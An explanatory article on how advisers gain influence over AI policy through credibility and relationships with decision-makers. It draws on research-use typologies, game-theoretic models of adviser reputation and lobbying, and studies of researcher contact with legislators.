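# Credibility and Relationships with Decision-Makers as a Route to Influence on AI Policy

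## What does influence through credibility and relationships mean?

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) take a lot of advice from outsiders, such as academics, staff at think tanks and campaign groups, and employees of companies that build AI systems. Influence through credibility and relationships depends on what decision-makers think of the person advising them and whether the two are in contact. For example, a minister's adviser with a question about a draft bill might call a researcher who gave her a straight answer last year, then add his suggestion to the draft largely because she believes him. People also influence policy through votes, campaign money, lawsuits and protest, and often combine these with personal standing.

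"Decision-maker" means anyone whose choice can change policy, such as a legislator, minister, senior official or regulator. It also includes the staff who advise them, who often decide what their employer reads.

### Credibility, trust, reputation and access

Credibility is the degree to which a listener thinks a source is both competent and honest. This definition goes back at least to the 1950s, when the Yale Group of persuasion researchers defined a communicator's credibility as expertness plus trustworthiness, according to *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. People can believe a source has one of these qualities but not the other. For example, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people generally rate scientists as highly competent but often find them lacking in what psychologists call warmth, which includes seeming to want to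 be sincere and truthful.

Trusting someone involves more than having a good opinion of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, it means accepting vulnerability to them and relying on their competence and willingness to do what they are trusted to do. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what can happen when things go wrong. A person we trusted can betray us, whereas an alarm clock that fails can only disappoint us. A legislator who repeats an adviser's figure in a debate without checking it takes this kind of risk. If she checks every figure first, she may still be relying on him, but she trusts him less.

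The adviser's motive matters in this dispute. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep the relationship going. By that standard, a lobbyist is trustworthy if she gives officials accurate numbers so that they will invite her back. Baier, who thought trusting people means counting on their goodwill, would say only that the officials can rely on her. Hardin also observed that we usually trust people only to do particular things, so A may trust B to do X but perhaps not Y.

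A source's reputation is what people who have not dealt with it believe about it, based on its record and what others tell them. Access is the ability to get a decision-maker's attention through a meeting, call or message.

Any of these can exist without the others. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives an example of access without much credibility. She is a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI and briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, yet she writes that she lacks the authority to persuade them on her own that AI could cause human extinction. So she shows them a 2023 statement warning of that risk and the names of the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who signed it. The opposite case is a university researcher whom every official considers sound but who knows nobody in the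 ministry when officials draft the bill. A scientist with a great reputation can lose officials' confidence ten minutes into a meeting by dodging a question. A committee aide may trust a company's lobbyist to keep a draft confidential while believing none of her forecasts. The aide may also think the rival party's expert is able and truthful but would not show him the draft.

### Who decides what

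How much influence an adviser gains from being trusted depends on who trusts them. Legislators vote on statutes, propose amendments and question ministers, but a single legislator rarely settles anything alone unless she sponsors the bill or chairs the committee. Her staff can't vote, but they write her questions and amendments and sift the briefings she is sent.

In the executive, ministers choose which bills to bring forward and how to use the powers they already have. A ministerial adviser, usually a political appointee who works for the minister personally, may have no formal power. British advisers cannot authorise public spending or manage civil servants. But the adviser is often the last person to speak to the minister before a decision. Civil servants, the permanent officials, write the papers that set out the options, and they fill in the definitions, thresholds and deadlines. They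 tend to stay when the minister leaves. Regulators enforce laws made by others, within the powers the law gives them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models.

Officials can use executive power abruptly. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2026 directive in which the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide. Officials imposed the suspension and lifted it 18 days later at their own discretion, with no statutory process. Tucker and colleagues call such interventions reckless.

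International secretariats, the permanent staff of bodies such as the United Nations (UN), have the least formal authority, since member states make the decisions. But they arrange the meetings, prepare papers and explain the rules of procedure, which gives them more influence than their formal role does. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated about AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes UN entities lobbying governments for stronger mandates and interpreting the rules in their own interest. Partly for this reason, governments intended to limit the UN itself to administrative and logistical support when they set up its scientific panel on AI, a group of forty experts.

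### Three ways to use research

Even when an adviser reaches the right person, it is not obvious what it would mean for that person to use the advice. The standard answers come from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how officials use social science. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out her categories. Instrumental use happens when research directly changes a specific decision. Conceptual use happens when research changes how decision-makers understand a problem. Strategic use, which Weiss called tactical, happens when somebody cites research to defend a position already taken. (She had a further category, for cases where a law or budget rule obliges officials to apply evidence.)

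Suppose a researcher shows that a common safety test misses dangerous behaviour in AI models. If a regulator rewrites its testing guidance as a result, this is instrumental use of the research. If officials some years later no longer treat a passed test as proof of safety, but few remember why, the use is conceptual. If a minister who already wanted a stricter law cites the research against the opposition, the use is strategic.

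The threefold scheme simplifies Weiss's 1979 paper, which listed seven meanings of research use, according to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. The paper distinguished two uses that "strategic" now covers: research as ammunition for people who have already made up their minds, and research that an agency commissions for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as deflecting criticism.

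Weiss thought direct use of research was rare, and called the expectation that commissioned studies will settle decisions "wildly optimistic", because so many conditions have to be met at once. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Somebody must have identified the missing information. The research must fit the circumstances, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive while the decision-makers are still considering the question, and make sense to them. It also must not conflict with strong political interests. A working relationship helps with several of these conditions, because an adviser who talks to officials knows which decision is pending, when it will be made, and what form of answer would help. The relationship cannot make an unclear finding clear, and it does little about the political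 interests.

The National Research Council agrees that direct use is the exception, and cites an estimate that programmes tied to evidence of effectiveness took less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Conceptual use is probably much more common, as Conaway concludes in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* from Weiss's work and a career linking research with policy. Weiss warned that oversimplified and false ideas also spread through this slow process, and that the result could be "endarkenment". Strategic use is easier to defend than scientists usually allow. The National Research Council argues that when one side cites evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore, and evidence gains a larger place in the debate over time.

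In practice, these categories are hard to tell apart. Researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and officials themselves probably cannot say exactly how a piece of research affected them. An adviser who hears her own phrase in a minister's speech therefore does not know whether she changed his mind or gave him wording for something he already planned to do. AI policy research faces the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a careers guide for people entering the field, acknowledges that it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference to a policy that passed.

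### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) explain why decision-makers act on some expert information and ignore the rest. Their explanation has become a common reference point, mostly through their later article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They start with one scientist advising one decision-maker. Unless the two talk about which questions the decision-maker faces, the scientist will probably answer the wrong ones, and the advice will lack salience, or relevance to the decision. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker has to choose whom to believe, so credibility matters too. If there is also a second decision-maker with different interests, both will want to know whether the process that produced the advice treated their concerns fairly. Cash and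 colleagues call this legitimacy.

They claim that information has to be sufficiently relevant, credible and legitimate at the same time, for every audience that matters. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance, and the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored it because it addressed questions they did not much care about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose founders had taken great care over peer review, had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists took part.

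Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Working closely with decision-makers makes advice more relevant, but it can reduce the advisers' credibility if outsiders suspect that politics has distorted the science. Keeping scientists at a distance protects their credibility, but they then lose touch with what the decision is about. This problem is especially acute for people who seek influence through relationships, because they rely on closeness to decision-makers.

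The framework works better as a checklist than as a way of predicting which advice will succeed. It came out of case studies of water management, farming, fisheries and climate forecasting. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and vary, but not where they lie, so anyone can explain a failure afterwards by pointing to whichever test seems weakest. Cash and Belloy (2020) revisited the model in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* and called their support for it tentative.

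It does work as a checklist for sorting the arguments over the UN's AI panel. Few doubt the members' expertise. Tucker and colleagues say they do not question the integrity of the panel's prominent members. They want to know how the panel chose its priorities, how it handled disagreement and what interests its members hold, which are mostly questions of legitimacy. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.) Oweke notes that four of the forty experts have their main job at large US technology companies.

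### Inside and outside work

People who want to influence AI policy also have to choose between inside work and outside work, though many organisations do both. Inside work means giving advice within institutions or directly to officials, mostly out of public view, for example by writing a memo for one ministerial adviser or commenting on a draft code of practice. Outside work means trying to change policy through the press, public statements, campaigns and public opinion.

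The difference between inside and outside work is separate from the difference between private and public work, which concerns who can see it. An expert who testifies to a legislative committee is doing inside work, because she speaks directly to decision-makers, but anybody can watch. A campaigner who briefs a journalist off the record is doing outside work in private. Both inside and outside work can target either the executive or the legislature, since an open letter can target a regulator and a private memo can go to a legislator's office. ControlAI's briefings mix these categories, because staff meet privately with legislators and ask them to support a campaign publicly. Either kind of work can suit an honest broker, who sets out the range of options, or an issue advocate, who argues for one.

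### Why AI policy leans on trusted people

Busy politicians depend on people they trust, and the pressure to do so is stronger than usual in AI. The first reason is a shortage of staff. García Martínez found that British MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them occupied with constituency work, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. This is one campaigner's impression rather than a survey result, but these parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting about AI, so their colleagues may well know less.

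Credibility and relationships also matter when officials must decide quickly. An official with two weeks to decide cannot commission a study, but she can call someone who already knows the subject. Formal scientific assessments take longer. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years. The UN's AI panel must report every year and can issue short briefs between reports, with less scientific scrutiny, but even that is slow compared with the Commerce Department's directive, which lasted 18 days.

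AI companies hold much of the information a legislator's aide needs. The UN panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them. Forty experts with a UN mandate could not avoid this reliance, and the aide will not be able to either. She needs someone who can tell her how far to trust the companies' figures.

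Experts also disagree with one another. The panel's report presents a broad consensus, with the note that "no member endorses every point". Cash and colleagues observe that decision-makers who cannot assess technical claims judge credibility "by proxy", by looking at who took part, how they worked, and which organisations have been right before. Disagreement makes this harder, because opponents of a policy can always point to a dissenting expert. One remedy is to give decision-makers a more reliable source than their acquaintances. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, organise statements of scientific consensus, using the IPCC as a guide. Where no such statement exists, officials rely on people they know, who need not be independent researchers. They can also be lobbyists, who can be just as quick to return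 a call. Several of the parliamentarians and staffers whom García Martínez met told her that technology firms often lobby them.

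## Why does it matter who gives the advice?

Officials who cannot check a claim about AI have to judge it partly by who makes it. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s with models of "cheap talk", meaning advice that the listener cannot verify and that the adviser loses nothing by giving. The models are simple and not specific to AI, but they help explain why a minister can act on a warning from one person and ignore the same warning from another. Political scientists have offered two rival accounts of why advisers matter. In one, advisers do work that legislators have no time for, and in the other, they shape what governments think their interests are.

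### When adviser and listener want different things

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something a decision-maker doesn't. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the adviser reports only a range that contains the truth. The adviser can convey more when their aims are closer.

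*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of notes for an MIT course, gives a version that can be solved by hand. Suppose the seriousness of a risk lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of her rule to match the risk exactly. Her adviser wants it stricter by an amount b, say 0.1, and she knows this. Each of them dislikes a rule in proportion to the square of its distance from the strictness they want. If the regulator took the adviser's figures at face value, he would report 0.6 when the risk was 0.5 and get the rule he wanted. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, he would respond by adding 0.2, and soon she could learn nothing from his exact figures.

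The regulator can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and "low" means below 0.3. She sets the strictness at the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who knows that the risk is exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the risk is lower he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him. But he has to use the same word for a risk of 0.35 and a risk of 0.95.

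In general, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, so an adviser who is inclined to exaggerate can be fairly precise about small risks but only vague about large ones. He can distinguish up to seven ranges if b is 0.01 and up to three if b is 0.05. If b is 0.25 or more, nothing he says is informative. In the example, the adviser would also do better on average if he could bind himself to report honestly, because the regulator's mistakes hurt him too.

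A laboratory test, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, found that messages became less informative as the players' aims diverged. It gave weaker support to the prediction that actions would also match the truth less often, at least when the differences in aims were small.

In the model, the listener knows exactly what the adviser wants, and they deal with each other only once. Neither is usually true of a minister and the people who brief her.

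### Earning trust and cashing it in

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives, deals with him repeatedly, and can learn about him only from what he does. The adviser becomes credible by being consistently accurate and useful. Suppose an honest adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, while an enemy reports the opposite of what he believes and is therefore right 10 per cent of the time. If the listener first thinks the two equally likely, one accurate report raises her trust (the probability she gives to his being honest) from 0.50 to 0.90.

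An enemy who thinks ahead can tell the truth on small matters until the listener believes him, then lie when the stakes are high enough, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation. A good record therefore protects the listener least when one decision matters to the adviser far more than all the later ones combined. A company's lobbyist might be scrupulous for years and then mislead officials about the one bill that threatens its main product. Long relationships can work without a contract for the same reason, since an adviser who expects many more meetings has more to lose by lying. Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness also relies on this motive.

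### When honest advisers shade the truth

*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) showed that an adviser may not tell the truth even if she wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. Sobel had assumed that such an adviser would. Morris's leading example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the decision-maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. So she may recommend a policy she thinks mistaken, just to keep her influence. The decision-maker then learns nothing from her recommendation, because she might have made it whatever she believed.

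An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. A minister must judge whether an AI system is dangerous, and before taking advice she puts the probability at 0.3. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest, in which case he is right 90 per cent of the time, or an alarmist who always warns. The alarmist is a simplified version of the biased adviser in Morris's model.

If an honest adviser and an alarmist each assess the same 1,000 such systems, 300 of which are dangerous, the honest adviser will warn about 270 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 70 of the 700 safe ones. The alarmist will warn about all 1,000. Of these 1,340 warnings, 570 concern dangerous systems, so for a minister who doesn't know which adviser she has, a warning raises the probability of danger from 0.30 to 570/1,340, or about 0.43. If she knew her adviser was honest, a warning would raise it to 270/340,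 or about 0.79.

Her trust in him also changes. It starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.25 as soon as he warns, because only 340 of the 1,340 warnings come from the honest adviser. If the system then proves safe, her trust falls to 0.09 (70 of the 770 false warnings). If the system proves dangerous, her trust recovers only to 0.47 (270 of the 570 true warnings), because the alarmist warns about every dangerous system, while the honest adviser misses some. A reassurance raises her trust to 1, even if it turns out to be wrong, because an alarmist never gives one.

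Now suppose the minister suspects that her adviser is a company apologist who always reassures her. Over 1,000 cases, an honest adviser would give 660 reassurances, 30 of them mistaken, while an apologist would give 1,000, 300 of them mistaken. After a reassurance, the probability of danger is therefore 330/1,660, or about 0.20, which comforts her only slightly. If she knew the adviser was honest, a reassurance would lower it to 0.05. A warning still has full force, because an apologist would never give one.

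| | She suspects an alarmist | She suspects a company apologist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger after a warning | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Probability of danger after a reassurance | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Trust after a warning that proves true | 0.47 | 1 |
| Trust after a warning that proves false | 0.09 | 1 |
| Trust after a reassurance that proves true | 1 | 0.47 |
| Trust after a reassurance that proves false | 1 | 0.09 |

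Morris proves that whenever advice carries any information in his model, the message a biased adviser favours lowers trust in whoever sends it and the opposite message raises it, whatever happens afterwards. An honest adviser who sees danger but might look like an alarmist therefore has a reason to keep quiet. In the example, trust in him averages about 0.39 if he warns and 1 if he doesn't.

Whether the honest adviser hides the danger depends on how much he cares about later decisions. If he keeps quiet, the minister makes a worse decision now. Morris measures that harm by the square of the gap between her action and the truth. By this measure, the adviser gains from hiding the danger only if later decisions of the same kind matter to him about eight times as much as this one. Morris also shows that when later decisions matter enough, nobody's advice conveys anything. But advice is sure to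 fail completely only when the present decision matters little relative to later ones.

The minister's suspicion also benefits her, because it makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps her find out who they are. Morris calls these the discipline and sorting effects, and finds that either can outweigh the loss of honest advice.

Morris's conclusion depends on the minister suspecting a bias in one known direction. Suppose instead that the minister sees a one-half chance that the adviser is honest, a one-quarter chance that he is an alarmist, and a one-quarter chance that he is an apologist. Accurate advice of either kind then raises trust from 0.50 to 0.64, and mistaken advice lowers it to 0.17, which is how most people imagine a reputation works. If there are more than two possible messages, Morris expects advisers to favour those near the middle. He also assumes that honest advisers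 care only about what officials decide. An adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake would be more likely to speak up.

### The trouble with rare catastrophes

People who warn about extreme risks from AI are in a worse position than the example suggests, because most listeners think those risks improbable. Suppose the danger has a prior probability of 0.01 and everything else stays the same. Of 1,000 systems, ten are dangerous. The honest adviser warns about nine of them and about 99 safe ones, so eleven out of twelve of his warnings are false alarms. A warning from someone who might be an alarmist raises the probability of danger only from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If the honest adviser warns, the trust he can expect to have afterwards falls from 0.50 to about 0.12. He is also more tempted to keep quiet, because later decisions now need to matter only about four times as much as this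 one for silence to be worthwhile.

An honest adviser whom the minister suspects of being a company apologist does much better. He mostly reassures, and he is almost always right because disasters are rare. He can expect to keep trust of about 0.47.

These numbers leave out some problems with real warnings. If officials act on a warning and nothing happens, nobody can easily tell whether they averted a disaster or believed a false alarm. A warning about the next twenty years may not be settled while the minister is in office, and in that case the adviser loses trust by giving it and has no chance to regain it. A claim that there is a one in ten chance of disaster is also hard to prove right or wrong.

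But the minister doesn't have to believe a warning to act on it. A 1.7 per cent chance of a catastrophe could justify a modest precaution, such as a duty to report accidents, though a ban would be harder to justify. The chance that a warning is correct also depends on how often the honest adviser raises false alarms. If he warned about only 1 per cent of safe systems instead of 10 per cent, nearly half of his warnings would be correct. So experts have good reason to warn of rare events sparingly, though they disagree about how blunt to be when they do.

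### What might restore belief

One remedy is for advisers to make smaller claims that people can check soon, such as how next year's AI models will do on particular safety tests. If good and bad results are equally likely, an honest adviser has a 97 per cent chance of predicting at least one good result in five forecasts, whereas the alarmist in the example will never predict one. This remedy has the weakness Sobel identified, because a cleverer alarmist would forecast the tests accurately in order to be believed about the catastrophe. Morris finds that biased advisers do this mainly when their reputation is middling, since those with very good or very bad reputations have less to gain from one more honest report. Someone can also predict test results well without knowing much about unprecedented disasters.

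It is better still if the adviser can prove what he knows. Morris's problem arises because expert judgement is "soft". He notes that concern for their reputations could keep advisers honest if they could later prove what they had seen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An adviser who gives the regulator a test that its own staff can run moves partway from the first situation to the second. He can still leave out tests that gave contrary results, so the regulator should ask what other tests he ran.

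Statements against interest are even more persuasive in the example. A suspected alarmist is fully believed when he says that a system is safe, as is a suspected apologist who says that it is dangerous. Wolitzky explains the intuition for a related result in the Crawford and Sobel model, where an adviser with a known bias towards high figures can credibly "confess" that the truth is as low as it could be. An expert on catastrophic risk can thus gain credibility by saying which fears about AI he thinks are overblown. This has to be advice he would have given anyway, though. If he plays down real dangers to seem balanced, he is doing what Morris's social scientist does. It can also be hard to tell what someone's interests are. An AI company that warns about AI seems to be speaking against its interest, but the rules it wants might also keep out smaller competitors.

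The third remedy is independent confirmation, and how much it helps depends on how the advisers' motives are related. Suppose the prior probability of danger is again 0.3, and two advisers both warn, each with an even chance of being an alarmist. If their motives and evidence are unconnected, the probability of danger rises to 0.56, compared with 0.43 after one warning. If the minister instead thinks they are either both honest or both alarmists, perhaps because they belong to the same movement, the second warning adds almost nothing and the probability stays at 0.43, even though they looked at separate evidence. If one is a suspected alarmist and the other a suspected company apologist, and both warn, the probability rises to 0.87.

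This may be why the statement García Martínez shows parliamentarians is useful to her. The company heads who signed it seem to have reasons to say the opposite, and that matters much more than the number of names.

### Lobbyists as extra staff

All of these models treat advice as an attempt to change what somebody believes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that most direct lobbying of the US Congress does not aim to change beliefs. They note that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be an odd way to persuade people or buy votes. A careful study they cite also found farm groups giving only about $180 more to win a vote on the 1985 farm bill, an implausibly low price if they were buying votes. Nor does vote buying explain why think tanks with no donations or voters to offer still get plenty of meetings.

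They argue that legislators are short of time. To change policy, a legislator has to draft amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues, while she and her staff also deal with several other issues. Lobbyists specialise in one issue. They give her policy analysis, news of what other legislators are planning, and practical help such as writing a speech. With this help, she does more of what she already wanted to do.

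How much more time an office spends on AI depends on the form of the help. Suppose an office spends a tenth of its time on AI, and a researcher writes a speech that saves it ten days. In the simplest version of the model, the office puts only about one of those days back into AI and spends the rest on its other priorities. An office that already spent half its time on AI would put back five. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the legislator has to contribute her own time to benefit. If the researcher offers to help draft an amendment, an aide must stop doing something else to work on it with him, so more of the office's effort moves to AI.

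The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, particularly those with the power to get things done, such as committee leaders. They will leave opponents alone and seldom bother with the undecided. Legislators will also call lobbyists. Lobbying should mainly affect how hard allies work, so a study that looks only for changed votes will miss much of the influence. Hall and Miler extend the argument to the oversight of government agencies, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge an agency's decisions.

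Credibility matters in this account too, but it is easier to establish. A lobbyist who shares the legislator's goal has no reason to mislead her, as Crawford and Sobel would also predict. Hall and Deardorff add that a lie can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill. They concede that allies may share a goal and still disagree about the details of a bill, and the lobbyist can then be tempted to mislead.

They also accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, and expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom hold together.

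The subsidy model assumes that legislators already know what they want, so it may fit AI less well than it fits farm subsidies. García Martínez's briefings for parliamentarians who mostly knew little about AI look much more like persuasion than like help for committed allies. The model probably describes AI policy better once a legislator has taken up the subject and needs help drafting an amendment. Experiments on lobbying and contact test some of these predictions more directly.

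### Networks of experts

Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a collection on international policy, examined the earlier stage, when governments do not yet know what they want. A government faced with a thinning ozone layer, for example, might not know which policy would serve it best. It turns to specialists, and how they describe the problem affects what it decides its interests are.

Haas called the networks that supply such advice epistemic communities. Their members may come from different professions, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their influence begins when officials are uncertain about a problem and look for advice. The experts then interpret the problem for them. If members later take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation becomes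 part of how those institutions work and can outlast the conditions that produced it.

Haas therefore predicts the most influence over officials who have not made up their minds, with whom Hall and Deardorff would expect lobbyists to spend little time. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of policymaking. A network might first persuade a government that AI models need testing before release, and its members might later help sympathetic legislators write the law.

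The collection's case studies, on subjects such as whaling, nuclear arms control and the ozone layer, looked for influence by comparing officials' beliefs over time and by comparing countries with and without an active expert network. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because countries with active experts may differ in other ways too. Haas himself stresses that powerful states limit what experts can achieve. In one case, British and American planning of the postwar economy, experts could agree only on matters well away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that research on the idea had advanced little since 1992 and mostly consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists.

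AI may not have an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its experts disagree so much about the causes and size of the risks. But experts may not need to agree completely to influence policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits American arms-control experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind nuclear arms control, yet describes them as several factions with common ground against their rivals. AI researchers who disagree about extinction risk might likewise unite behind independent testing.

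Shared beliefs can make a network less persuasive to officials who suspect its members of a common bias. These officials will give little extra weight to a tenth member who agrees with the other nine. Officials who trust the members may instead take their agreement as a sign that the question is settled.

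## Does contact with researchers change what decision-makers do?

For decades, officials and researchers have told interviewers that personal contact helps research get into policy. Researchers have since tested this by randomly choosing which legislators or mayors receive research, briefings or meetings. These experiments support the claim less strongly than the interviews do, and most measure outcomes short of a change in policy.

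Contact with researchers can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. A researcher may meet a legislator without changing her mind. Even if she comes to agree with him, she may leave his idea out of her bill, and if she includes it, the bill may never become law.

### What officials and researchers say

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies, most of them about health. Forty-nine listed collaboration between researchers and policymakers as helpful, and 39 listed relationships with policymakers. Only access to research came up more often than collaboration, in 65 studies. About two-thirds of the 145 mentioned contact, collaboration or a related factor, such as good timing.

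These counts measure how often people mention contact, not how much it helps. Most of the studies reported what people thought or remembered. Only 14 offered documentary proof of how policymakers had used evidence, and 11 reported direct observation. People with academic posts wrote 137 of the 145 reports, and when the participants included researchers, they often outnumbered the officials. Researchers who have spent years building relationships with a ministry have reason to think the effort worthwhile, and officials may like to say that they listen to scientists. Oliver and colleagues complain of a "remarkable dearth of reliable empirical evidence" about how policymakers use research.

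Their review updated an earlier one, which covered 24 studies and ranked personal contact first among the things that help. The update covered more studies and ranked clear and accessible research first and relationships second. The two reviews had different scopes, so this doesn't show that contact has become less important. Ten years later, in *Research evidence communication for policy-makers*, Barreto, de Melo and colleagues (2024) screened about 6,000 records on communicating research to health policymakers and kept 16 documents. They still found too little evidence on how well the various methods work.

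Researchers sometimes think officials neglect their work because officials judge research by different standards. Janet Weiss and Carol Weiss tested this idea in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research* (Weiss and Weiss, 1981) by interviewing 100 social scientists and 155 decision-makers in mental health. The two groups judged research in much the same ways, which the social scientists had not expected. If this holds elsewhere, officials may need contact with researchers more to get hold of the research at all than to have it put in their terms.

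Congressional staff say they want more expert help. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) reports that in a 2016 survey, 81 per cent of senior staffers called access to high-quality, non-partisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. Staff who want expertise may still not act on it, and they also have to decide what to use it for.

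### What congressional offices use science for

American fellowship schemes give scientists and engineers much closer contact with decision-makers than occasional meetings do, by placing them in congressional offices for a year alongside legislative staff. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, compared how often fellows and legislative staff used science strategically and how often they used it substantively. Substantive use means helping the office form a new position, so it covers both instrumental and conceptual use. The researchers expected fellows to make more substantive use of science, because fellows have the training and the time to explore a subject.

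Fellows used science substantively no more often than congressional staff did. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the research for animal advocates, reports that staff used science strategically 73 per cent of the time and substantively 19 per cent, compared with 68 and 18 per cent for fellows. The researchers interviewed 42 staff members and surveyed 68 fellows. A similar study in the 1980s put substantive use in congressional committees at about 17 per cent.

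Akerlof and colleagues conclude that the structure and culture of Congress limit what expertise can do there, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers classified each use of science by whether the office already had a position on the issue, and a one-year fellow inherits most of those positions. Her share of substantive use could match her colleagues' even if she had great influence over the few questions still open. The study also covered energy, natural resources and science, on which the parties are unusually divided, so offices working on other subjects may have more open questions.

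Fellows ran into fewer obstacles than staff. Staff had most trouble when their office had no position yet: 94 per cent then said they lacked time, compared with 67 per cent when the office had already decided, and more struggled to find information or to know whom to ask. Akerlof and colleagues had predicted this. Advocacy groups bring evidence to the office on divisive issues, but staff have to look for it themselves on quieter ones. A call from a researcher therefore probably helps an undecided office more, even though an office that has decided is more likely to be looking for evidence at any given moment.

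Close to 60 per cent of staff also found it hard to explain science to people outside the office, a problem that earlier studies had not identified. This matters because members of Congress spend much of their effort on speeches and statements. A researcher who supplies two clear sentences for a speech can help, but this is more likely to strengthen a member's position than to change it.

Evidence can also reach the right person in time and still not change the decision. Fifty-eight per cent of the fellows said that other considerations had outweighed the science. Interviewees in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy in the state legislature, said the same happened with controversial subjects such as vaccine mandates. One said that questions about a member's district and about who opposed the bill tended to take priority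 over research. Another recalled that when the legislature cut its research staff to save money, the people with expertise "were the lobbyists now".

### Getting a meeting

Congressional staff often respond to researchers they don't know if the researchers keep e-mailing. In *Pulling back the curtain*, Long, Smith and colleagues (2021) e-mailed staff without an introduction to ask them to take a survey. About half replied, and 64 per cent of those agreed to take part. That is roughly a third of everyone contacted, compared with 9 to 15 per cent in earlier surveys. Long and colleagues warn that anyone hoping to match this rate should expect to send repeated e-mails, which is laborious.

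Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021) reports that 80 staff members answered 68 questions about how they used research, how much they valued it, how often they dealt with researchers and where they got their information. The main purpose was to develop a questionnaire that could detect change. The questionnaire relies on what staff say about themselves. But if offices are randomly chosen to meet researchers, a difference between their staff's answers and those from other offices is better evidence than the answers alone.

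The same team runs the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme at Pennsylvania State University that arranges contact between academics and congressional offices. Its staff first ask an office what it is working on and what evidence it needs. They then search a network of researchers for people with the right expertise, train them and bring them to meet the office's staff. After that, the researchers may write fact sheets, give briefings, testify or comment on a draft bill. The programme expects them to act as honest brokers and forbids lobbying.

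*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with ten offices. Staff made 79 requests for evidence, and about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomised trial on child and family policy, run during the Congress that began in 2019. The team randomly assigned 96 offices to the programme or to a comparison group that received only publicly available research materials. Separately, they assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to standard training materials. Over the following months, researchers in the comparison group had less and less to do with policymakers, while those in the programme stayed involved and learned more about lobbying rules. This suggests that researchers are less likely to give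 up when someone arranges the meetings for them.

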